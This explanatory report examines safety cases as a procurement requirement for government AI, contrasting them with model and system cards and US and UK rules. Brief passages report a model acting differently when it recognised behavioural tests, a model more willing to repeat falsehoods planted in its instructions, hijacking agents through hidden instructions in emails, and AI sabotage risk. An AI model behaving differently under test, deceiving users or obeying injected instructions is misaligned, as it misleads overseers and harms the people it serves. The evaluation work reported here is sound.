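# Safety cases for AI systems as a documentation requirement in government procurement

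## What a safety case is and why a government buyer would ask for one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear operators have had to write them since 1965, and chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and the armed forces took up the practice later. In the past few years researchers and some AI companies have proposed the same method for systems built on language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. In one version of the idea, a supplier would have to produce a safety case for an AI system before selling it to a government body.

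A hypothetical purchase shows the problem a safety case is meant to solve. A software integrator offers a welfare department an assistant for its website, which will answer the public's questions about what benefits they can claim, how and by when. The integrator rents the language model from another company and has added written instructions, a search over the department's guidance pages and a button for reaching a human adviser. The sales pack contains high scores on general tests and a long document in which the model's developer describes its own checks. The official who must decide knows that one wrong answer about a deadline could cost a claimant months of rent, but she cannot work out from the pack how often this assistant will make such mistakes with her department's rules.

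### The definition, part by part

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard that the ministry applies to its contractors. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and must show that a product, service or system is safe for one stated application in one stated environment. *Safety cases at AISI*, a research plan from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, applies the same wording to AI.

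Suppliers tend to leave out the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that people concentrate on evidence and don't explain how it relates to the safety requirements. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, repeats his rule that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. In the benefits example, a spreadsheet of test scores is evidence, but someone still has to explain why good scores on those questions mean that few claimants will be misinformed.

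The words "compelling" and "valid" put the burden of proof on whoever makes the case. The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case to a case in court, except that there is no presumption of innocence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) likewise assumes that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. If nobody has tested how the assistant handles questions in Polish, the department should treat that as a gap in the case, even though no one has found a fault.

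The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so somebody has to decide what level is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case's claim must concern outcomes. Claiming that the vendor followed a recognised testing procedure is not enough, because a vendor could follow the procedure faithfully and still sell an assistant that misleads people.

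The last words of the definition, about application and environment, limit the claim to an operating context: the users, tasks, data, tools and human checks for which it holds. Kelly called an argument for safety impossible without such a context. If the department later gave the benefits assistant to its own staff to help them decide whose payments to stop, the old case would not cover that use, even if the software were identical.

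The ministry's definition covers people and procedures as well as equipment, and it applies for the whole life of the system. The safety case is the full argument with all its supporting material, while the safety case report summarises that argument as it stands on a given date. Bidders will usually submit the report. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for the ministry's project teams, ties the size of a case to the complexity and risk of the system and allows for cases of a few pages.

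### Claim, argument and evidence

For the benefits assistant, one small piece of a case might look like this. The details are as invented as the assistant.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Members of the public who ask the assistant about a claim deadline will not miss it because of the answer, except at a rate the department has agreed to tolerate. |
| Argument | The assistant answers deadline questions only by quoting current departmental guidance, and it passes the person to a human adviser when it finds no matching passage. |
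| Evidence | Benefits officers' marking of the answers to 2,000 past enquiries; records of test handovers to advisers; the log of updates to the guidance pages. |

A good reviewer would challenge the middle row. If a claimant forgets to mention that her partner has just moved in, the assistant may accurately quote a rule that does not apply to her. Officers marking answers to past enquiries will miss this problem if they judge each answer only against the facts in the question. The vendor would need to add a supporting claim, perhaps that the assistant asks about changes in the household before it gives a date, and tests of whether it does.

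Real safety cases break claims into smaller ones in this way. In a worked example from the Military Aviation Authority, the claim that aircrew are competent rests on three smaller claims: that they have qualified, that they have flown recently enough and that someone assesses them periodically. Flying logbooks support the claim about recent flying, but only if supervisors check them every month, so the checking has to count as evidence too. Similarly, the department's guidance pages support the deadline claim only as long as somebody corrects them when the rules change.

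Once a safety case has dozens of claims, prose and tables become hard to follow. Goal Structuring Notation presents the argument as a diagram. The top box holds the main claim, or "goal". The levels below show the strategy for breaking that claim down, the smaller goals and finally the evidence. Context and assumptions have their own symbols. A reader can see which claims depend on a single test report and, if a later test contradicts that report, trace the lines upwards to find which claims have lost support.

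The notation does not improve the reasoning. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the Ministry of Defence's guidance, warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that reviewers find it harder to notice a missing branch than to check the branches in front of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, described diagrams yards long in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He also pointed out that making a safety case begins from the conclusion that the equipment is safe, and can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Military Aviation Authority, which drew its own example in PowerPoint, puts more trust in a team that includes operators and maintainers than in one expert with specialist software.

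### Rules that prescribe and rules that set a goal

Accidents drove much of the early history of safety cases. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. A new Act that year required nuclear plants to hold a licence, and keeping an adequate safety case became a standard licence condition.

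Other industries followed after disasters of their own. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical release at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers that handled large quantities of dangerous substances had to submit written safety reports. The offshore oil industry received its safety case regulations only in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building regulation have since adopted the method in some form.

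This spread came from a change in how British regulators wrote rules. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official, illustrates the change with two old factory laws. Regulations of 1965 prescribed a specific measure: after resetting the tools on a power press, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal instead. It required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced" and left the factory to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case regime goes further, because the operator must also identify the dangers and argue in writing that its measures deal with them. In the British regimes that Wilkinson describes, once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence by departing from it.

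An inspector can quickly check compliance with prescriptive rules, and Wilkinson reports that the power press rules, which inspectors enforced, were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. But presses were familiar machines with well-known dangers. Officials tended to write such rules after learning from accidents what to forbid. The rules could not keep up with new technology, and language models change within months. A rule requiring the vendor to test the benefits assistant on 1,000 questions would be simple to enforce, but the vendor could satisfy it with 1,000 easy questions.

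Wilkinson, a practitioner who favours the goal-setting approach, describes an oil company that, while preparing its safety case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million fixing the problem. He thinks the main benefit comes from preparing a case, more than from the finished document. Buhl and colleagues, who also favour the approach, concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. Because disasters are too rare to provide good statistics, the question may stay open for a long time.

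### Developer, vendor and deploying agency

In the traditional regimes, the operator writes the safety case because it creates the risk and knows the plant better than any inspector could. For the benefits assistant, no single organisation both creates the risk and knows the system that well.

The developer, which trained the language model, knows roughly what went into the training, which faults its own testers found and when it plans to replace the model, but it may never have heard of the department. The vendor, which holds the government contract, knows the instructions, the search tool and the handover to human advisers because it built them, though a vendor that resells someone else's product may know very little. The department is the deploying agency, which means it puts the system to use and is accountable for its effects. Its staff know which rules confuse people, who tends to call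 in a panic the day before a deadline, and what happens to a family whose claim fails.

The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a winch bought off the shelf. The manufacturer can supply a safety summary that covers the load limits, the ways the winch may jam and the danger of trapped hands. It cannot judge the risk of using the winch to lower a lifeboat, because that depends on the ship and the crew. The lifeboat system therefore has its own safety case, which draws on the winch summary, and the people preparing it may decide to put a guard around the winch. A model card or system card, in which a developer describes its model and tests, can at best serve the same purpose as the winch summary.

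The ministry also separates what a contractor supplies from what it must analyse, so a system integrator may have to analyse parts it did not make. A department could ask the same of its vendor, but the developer might not share the information the vendor needs for the analysis. The ministry's tender guidance addresses a similar problem by requiring a bidder that cannot disclose information, for reasons such as intellectual property, to define how it will deal with the gap. Only the ministry, never the contractor, can accept a risk to life.

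A safety case is poor if it is written without the people who use the system. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the makers of the Nimrod aircraft had written its safety case without involving the personnel who flew and maintained it. Recent work on AI safety cases by Buhl and colleagues covers only the companies that train the most capable models, and only catastrophic risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths. It expressly leaves out firms that build products on those models. A department can borrow its account of what a safety case is, but will find no argument there about misleading benefits advice. Government testing of the underlying model is not enough either, because the organisation that deploys an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves, according to Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders*.

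### The proposal to use procurement

In *Safety Cases for Procurement of AI*, Nicolai (2024) argues that governments should ask for a safety case when they buy an AI system. The paper was a four-week project for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, where it won a prize for policy design. It proposes the idea but does not test it. Nicolai starts from the pressure on public bodies to deliver more services, which leads them to get tools from private suppliers. She regards AI as a break with earlier digital government and argues that procurement frameworks had not caught up, even in the United States and Britain, where officials had revised their guidelines most recently. She favours safety cases because a buyer can ask for one without changing those frameworks, and because the company has to answer a single question: how does it know that its system is safe enough? She argues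 that this question matters more in public services, where a system's output can change the course of someone's life.

In an essay on public purchasing, the Open Contracting Partnership (2024) argues that buying AI is more like buying something hazardous than buying software. It says public buyers cannot yet rely on their traditional tools for reducing risk, which leaves them exposed to capture by the companies they buy from. It accepts that the comparison fits a spam filter less well than police use of facial recognition.

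Defence procurement offers a precedent. The Ministry of Defence may ask bidders for a draft safety case report when an outline of the safety argument would help it choose between them. The department in the example would also have the most leverage at that stage, because several vendors want the contract and none has it yet. Another reason the ministry gives is that its staff change posts often, and a written case preserves the grounds for a decision after the people who made it have moved on.

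Two features of the older regimes do not carry over easily. First, safety engineers begin a case at the design stage so that it can change the design. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for writing theirs mostly to justify the release of a finished model, and a government buyer gets involved even later. The department can make the vendor rewrite the assistant's instructions or restrict the questions it answers, but it has no say in how the developer trained the model. Second, Wilkinson counts a competent and independent regulator, with the legal power to stop the activity, among the conditions for a successful regime. The official who receives the vendor's sales pack can refuse to sign, but she wants the service and may have no engineer on staff who can judge whether the argument is sound.

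## How a safety case differs from a model card and a system card

The developer's long document in the vendor's sales pack is a system card, which the official could easily mistake for a safety case. It contains hundreds of test results and several firm judgements about risk, and it is probably the most detailed safety document she will receive. But those judgements are about the model the developer released, and she has to decide about an assistant another company built on it.

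### From model cards to system cards

Model cards came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a one- or two-page record of who made it, what it was intended for, how they tested it and where it performed badly. An example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs gave separate error rates by age and gender, because a single average could hide frequent failures in one group. Most models then did one job, so a buyer who needed that job done could learn a good deal from two pages.

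A data card describes a dataset rather than a model. The format, which Google researchers set out in 2022, covers where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, whom it represents and what uses it suits. In the benefits example, a data card would be most useful for the 2,000 past enquiries on which the vendor tested the assistant. If those enquiries all came from the website's contact form, they would leave out claimants who telephone because they struggle to write, so high marks on the test would be weak evidence that the assistant works for those claimants.

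Developers do not describe the text used to train a language model in this much detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. The card gives far more detail about testing. It runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including catastrophic risks, harmful requests, the model's honesty and its general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

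Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two names on the cover, are the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general release and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. Anthropic states which version it used for each test. A buyer needs to check this because the safeguards on Fable 5.1 can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This happened in 23% of runs in one set of security tests. Questions about housing benefit would rarely trigger a filter designed for cyberattacks, but "the model" can still be an imprecise description of what a customer receives.

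Some passages in the card do argue for a conclusion. Anthropic judges that the model cannot dramatically accelerate research in dangerous fields, and it gives two reasons: it has not seen AI double the pace of Anthropic's own progress for a sustained period, and the model is not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. A critic can challenge either reason. For ordinary factual mistakes, Anthropic reports scores and compares them with those of its earlier models, but does not conclude that the error rate is acceptable for any particular use.

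OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later and covers much of the same ground. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that people had flagged as containing mistakes. It warns that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use, and gives similar warnings about several other tests. The department can therefore learn that Astra makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but not how often it makes them in ordinary use.

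OpenAI also kept changing the card after publication. By 29 September it had rewritten parts of the section on the model's behaviour, corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two smaller models and a new line of agents. A vendor that cites a system card in a bid should give the date of the version it read.

### The documents side by side

| | Data card | Model card | System card | Safety case |
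|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object described | A dataset | A trained model | A released model or product, with the developer's safeguards | A system in use, including the vendor's additions, the staff and the public it serves |
| Question answered | What is in the data, and where did it come from? | What is the model for, and how well does it perform? | What did the developer test, and what did it find? | Is this system safe enough for this use? |
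| Acceptable level of risk | None given | Rarely given | The developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risks, but seldom for everyday errors | The responsible authority sets it for the stated use |
| Reasoning from results to a conclusion | None | Little | Some, mostly about whether to release the model | Throughout, with answers to contrary evidence |
| Who can use it | People who train or test models | People choosing a model | Buyers, integrators and researchers comparing models | The official who approves the system, its reviewers and the staff who run it |
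| When it expires | When the data change | When the developer replaces the model | When the developer replaces the model or its safeguards | When the system, its use or its setting changes, or when new evidence undermines the argument |

System cards go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, less than six weeks before the one for Fable 5.1. By 11 November the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the card for the next model. An older card is still an accurate record of the tests on its own model, but a department that bought an assistant running on Opus 5 could not assume that the same results held if the vendor moved it to Fable 5.2.

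The row on reasoning is the hardest to judge from a quick reading, because a card can report a worrying result without explaining what follows from it. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model took the situation for a test and let that influence a choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A safety case would have to address that finding before relying on the test results. The same problem could affect the benefits assistant if its underlying model answered the 2,000 enquiries more carefully because they looked like a test.

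### From a test score to a claim about claimants

Suppose the vendor's bid quotes a real result from the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a public set of factual questions from 41 subject areas, which the model had to answer from memory, without web search or documents. A correct answer scored 1, an incorrect answer scored −1, and declining to answer scored 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 points per question, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, and above all other Claude models.

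The vendor needs to add four things to this score to use it as support for its claim that the assistant's answers will make people miss deadlines no more often than the department tolerates.

The vendor must first show that the test is relevant. The questions measure what the model remembers, but the assistant is supposed to find the right passage in the department's guidance and quote it, so the score may not predict how well it does this. Memory could even be a hazard if the model gave last year's deadline instead of the one on the current page. The benefits officers' marking of answers to real enquiries is the evidence that fits the claim. The general score might still justify shortlisting this model.

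The integrator's changes also matter. Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1, but an ordinary software company would rent Fable 5.1 and add its own instructions, search tool and handover button. Instructions alone can change results a great deal. OpenAI gave several models office tasks designed to elicit mistakes such as unauthorised payments, first without and then with a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks with a harmful outcome fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and leaks of private data became slightly more common. A vendor cannot predict such effects from the model's score, so it has to test the finished assistant.

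The vendor also needs a threshold, and a net score of 0.57 is a poor basis for one. A model could get that score by answering 78.5% of questions correctly and 21.5% incorrectly, or by answering 57% correctly and declining the rest. A chart in the card gives the actual breakdown, but a bidder who quotes only the headline figure leaves it out. If the department tolerated one misleading answer about deadlines in every 1,000, it would need to know the share of wrong answers separately.

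The scoring also subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, a judgement about harm that the department might reject. Under this scoring, a model improves its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. For a claimant, a right answer saves a telephone call, while a wrong date can cost months of rent. If the department thought a wrong answer did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, the assistant should answer only when it was at least 99% sure and otherwise pass the person to an adviser. Anthropic could not have set that figure, because it depends on what happens to people who miss a deadline.

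Finally, the vendor has to look for counter-evidence, some of which is in the same card. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, it did worse than the other recent Claude models. When written instructions told it to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, it was more willing to comply if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. The vendor's instructions for the benefits assistant might include an out-of-date rule or tell the assistant to sound reassuring, so the vendor would need to test whether the model repeats an error planted in its instructions. Anthropic also notes that the model's output quality varies by language, which is a reason to test questions in Polish separately.

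In the end, almost all the support for the claim comes from tests of the assistant itself. The vendor has used the published score for little except choosing a model and finding weaknesses to investigate.

### Risk reports and safety case commitments

Some developers publish documents that come closer to a safety case than a system card does. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models on a given date and explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause catastrophe and the company's protective measures relate to one another. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic publishes a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report covers three dangers: AI systems that act against people's interests in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and help with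 chemical or biological weapons. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that Anthropic sets out its reasoning more formally for the first of these than for the others.

Anthropic said it called its 2025 pilot a "risk report" to signal that it was not arguing, as a safety case must, that it had achieved a specific level of risk fixed in advance. The pilot covered sabotage by AI systems, which Anthropic distinguished from problems such as hallucination, where a model confidently states falsehoods. Hallucination is among the most serious dangers for the benefits department.

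Outside reviewers have tested the reasoning in these reports. An internal review team and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the pilot report's redacted passages, and Anthropic (2025) asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 report, METR examined the section in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

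Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of public accounts of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. An updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept the finding of inadequate support.

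This is evidence that a written argument helps reviewers. METR could identify the weak step because Anthropic had stated how it got from the survey to its conclusion. If Anthropic had published only the survey results, a reviewer could have corrected the count but would have had no argument to criticize.

Outside review of the August report came more slowly. The blogger Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can require an outside review, had not done so when the report appeared. On 5 November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished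 data, but readers of its findings see much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions.

The August report also shows what can happen when a company that makes a safety argument also decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant help but says that they do not meet the new threshold.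 There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a British defence contractor that found its equipment close to the limit could not change that limit on its own.

Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. Under the September 2025 version, Google reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of several "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. The safety case is a detailed analysis meant to show that protective measures have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. Google itself decides whether a safety case is good enough. Bad advice about benefits would not trigger a review, however widespread it was.

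### How much developers disclose

A vendor building on someone else's model depends on what the developer chooses to publish. The most systematic measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 13 companies on 100 items of information about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*), and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

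Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average transparency score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. The fall may partly reflect changes to the test, since the researchers added new items and scored some secretive companies for the first time. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Stanford HAI, the university institute that announced the index, reports that they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they mitigate those risks. An integrator using a model from one of these companies could describe its own additions in detail and still leave a large gap in its safety case.

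The four companies that sell only to other businesses did much better than the other nine. On items about the data, labour and computing behind a model, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives them around five times as many points on average. Perhaps business customers insist on answers, which would be encouraging for government buyers, but four companies are too few to show the cause. The big developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that such companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to aim for high ones.

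The index has limits as a guide for procurement. It scored models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced. It also scores disclosure rather than results, so a company would earn the same point for publishing a terrible test result as an excellent one. Some items, such as environmental impact, matter to the public but would not help the benefits official judge whether the assistant will get a deadline wrong.

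A government department buying an AI model would benefit from records of what goes wrong once people start using it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, tracks whether 13 developers publish such information, including reports of incidents and broken usage rules. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for this work. If another public body had already found that the same model invented appeal deadlines, the department would want to know before signing.

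### Why a buyer should still ask for cards

Cards are still worth the official's time. They already exist, and US agencies now ask vendors for them under procurement rules. A developer writes a system card once and every customer can read it for free, whereas someone must prepare a safety case for each use. A small council may have no money for a full case and no one on its staff to review it.

Cards also let buyers compare models. Safety cases are poorly suited to this because each makes claims about a different system. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Each evaluation used about 1,800 attacks. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. The conditions differed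 somewhat, particularly in which safeguards were switched on, but the gap is large enough for a department to raise with bidders if its assistant will read documents that claimants upload. The comparison should count for less if the assistant reads only the department's own guidance pages, because outsiders have far fewer chances to plant instructions there.

The better cards also include unfavorable findings. Anthropic volunteered the decline in honesty that undercut the vendor's claim in the worked example, and OpenAI states in its card that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A vendor writing a safety case to win a contract has less reason to look for such findings, so a reviewer can use the card to check for any the vendor left out.

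How much more evidence the department needs depends on what could go wrong. For a tool that drafts minutes of internal meetings that attendees will correct, a system card and a morning's trial might provide nearly all the evidence for a one- or two-page safety case. The benefits assistant needs more evidence because it responds directly to people who may be unable to notice its mistakes, and a developer's card contains no tests of its answers to them.

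## What governments now require vendors to document

If the welfare department were part of the US federal government, the purchasing rules for language models would require its official to ask the vendor for a model card, a system card or something similar, but not to ask why the results in it meant that few claimants would miss a deadline. British defence rules require a safety case that covers AI risks, and suppliers must help to argue it. The European Union requires some reasoning, but mostly from developers and mostly for regulators to read.

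### The US budget office's list

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing, requires federal agencies to ask vendors for cards. Its memorandum M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order's two principles, the language models that agencies buy must be ideologically neutral and truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

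In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate uses of its product from inappropriate ones;
- model, system or data cards (Vought notes that few vendors produce all three);
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the two principles, for which a general inbox will do.

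An integrator can meet this minimum with very little work, and without testing the finished assistant on any benefits questions. The developer of the rented model has probably already written the first three documents, and the integrator can supply an email address for the fourth.

Agencies request these documents to check that a model is truthful and neutral, not that it is safe. The two overlap for the benefits assistant, since a wrong deadline is both untrue and harmful. But the memorandum sets no maximum rate of untrue answers and does not require the vendor to assess what happens to people who believe them. Good scores for political balance would count towards compliance, although political bias in a chatbot is unlikely to cause anyone to lose their home.

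An agency can ask for more documentation if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that public-facing models may need it. Several items on this enhanced list would help the benefits official. She could ask how the developer has instructed the model to respond when information is incomplete, as when the claimant forgets to mention that her partner has moved in. She could request scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions, in more than one language where necessary, and ask whether the product can make the model cite its sources. If the vendor did not develop the model, she could also ask what filters, instructions and further training it has added. Other items, such as disclosure of any training done outside the United States, have little to do with accuracy about benefits.

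Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The benefits official loses little by this, because nobody could determine the assistant's error rate from the weights. Buying through a reseller is a bigger problem for her, because the information her agency gets then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Vought acknowledges this in the memorandum and tells agencies to "consider these nuances", which gives an official little help if the developer won't cooperate.

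Agencies should make the requirements material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The requirements apply to solicitations issued after 11 December 2025, and agencies should add them to older contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend. National security systems are exempt. Models acquired under a free, open-source licence are also exempt, though agencies should still examine these models before use. The memorandum lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless the office's director decides otherwise.

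The memorandum does not stop the official from asking for a safety case. But requests for additional information under it should concern the two principles, so she would have to rely on her ordinary power to set the terms of a competition. Vought allows agencies to use the disclosures more broadly when comparing offers if the solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors. This fits Nicolai's argument that a buyer can ask for a safety case without new procurement law, but it means each agency has to think of asking.

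### What US agencies must do for high-impact uses

Two earlier memoranda issued by the same office in April 2025, M-25-21 and M-25-22, deal more directly with harm. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI and gives most of the work to agencies rather than vendors. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

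Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its real use and write an impact assessment. If the agency cannot see the source code, model or data, it must test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the answers. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on the public, the findings of an independent reviewer inside the agency, and an official's acceptance of the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, ensure that people can intervene, and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

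This assessment is probably the nearest thing to a safety case in US civilian procurement. The organisation responsible for the system writes it for a particular use, and a named person must accept the remaining risk. But an agency can complete every section without explaining how its tests support that acceptance. The benefits official could record that the assistant scored well, that a wrong answer might cost a claimant months of rent and that her director accepts the risk, without saying why the director thought the score was good enough.

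The definition also leaves it unclear whether the benefits assistant is high-impact. A system that decides who receives a payment plainly is. An agency in a hurry might classify an assistant that only tells people when to apply as ordinary customer service, because it makes no decisions. But a claimant who acts on a wrong date loses about as much as one whose application an automated system refused.

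M-25-22 applies these duties to purchasing. Agencies should tell bidders when a planned use is likely to be high-impact, and their contracts must require the vendor to support the required testing and monitoring. Agencies should also consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features. What an integrator must document therefore depends heavily on how the agency has classified the purchase.

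### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use, has proposed its own clause. The first draft, published in March 2026, was titled "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". After industry objected, GSA published a second draft in June, and its new title referred to safeguarding data within language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new title is apt, since much of the clause protects government information from vendors. The June draft also added an exception for trade secrets to the documentation requirements, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

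The final version, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, AI agents and similar tools when the model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause would cover the benefits assistant, but not a contractor's use of a chatbot only to draft its own internal memos.

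If compliance depends on how the agency configures the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure it. The contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model if their work involves government data. It must show that it has done so with attestations from those subcontractors and records of its own checks, so an integrator renting a hosted model also needs paperwork from the developer. On request, the contractor must hand over documents and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed this phrase from most of the clause but not from this part.

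For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the clause also requires a record of activity. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology writer Zava (2026), describes this record as a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. If the benefits assistant gave a claimant the wrong date, the record might show that it had retrieved an outdated page. GSA cautions in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a system does not perform or record a function, the contractor has nothing to summarise for it. A contractor that lacks a required capability when it wins the contract may develop it later on a best-efforts basis.

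The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. This requirement covers only the contractor's efforts, but a safety case must make a claim about outcomes.

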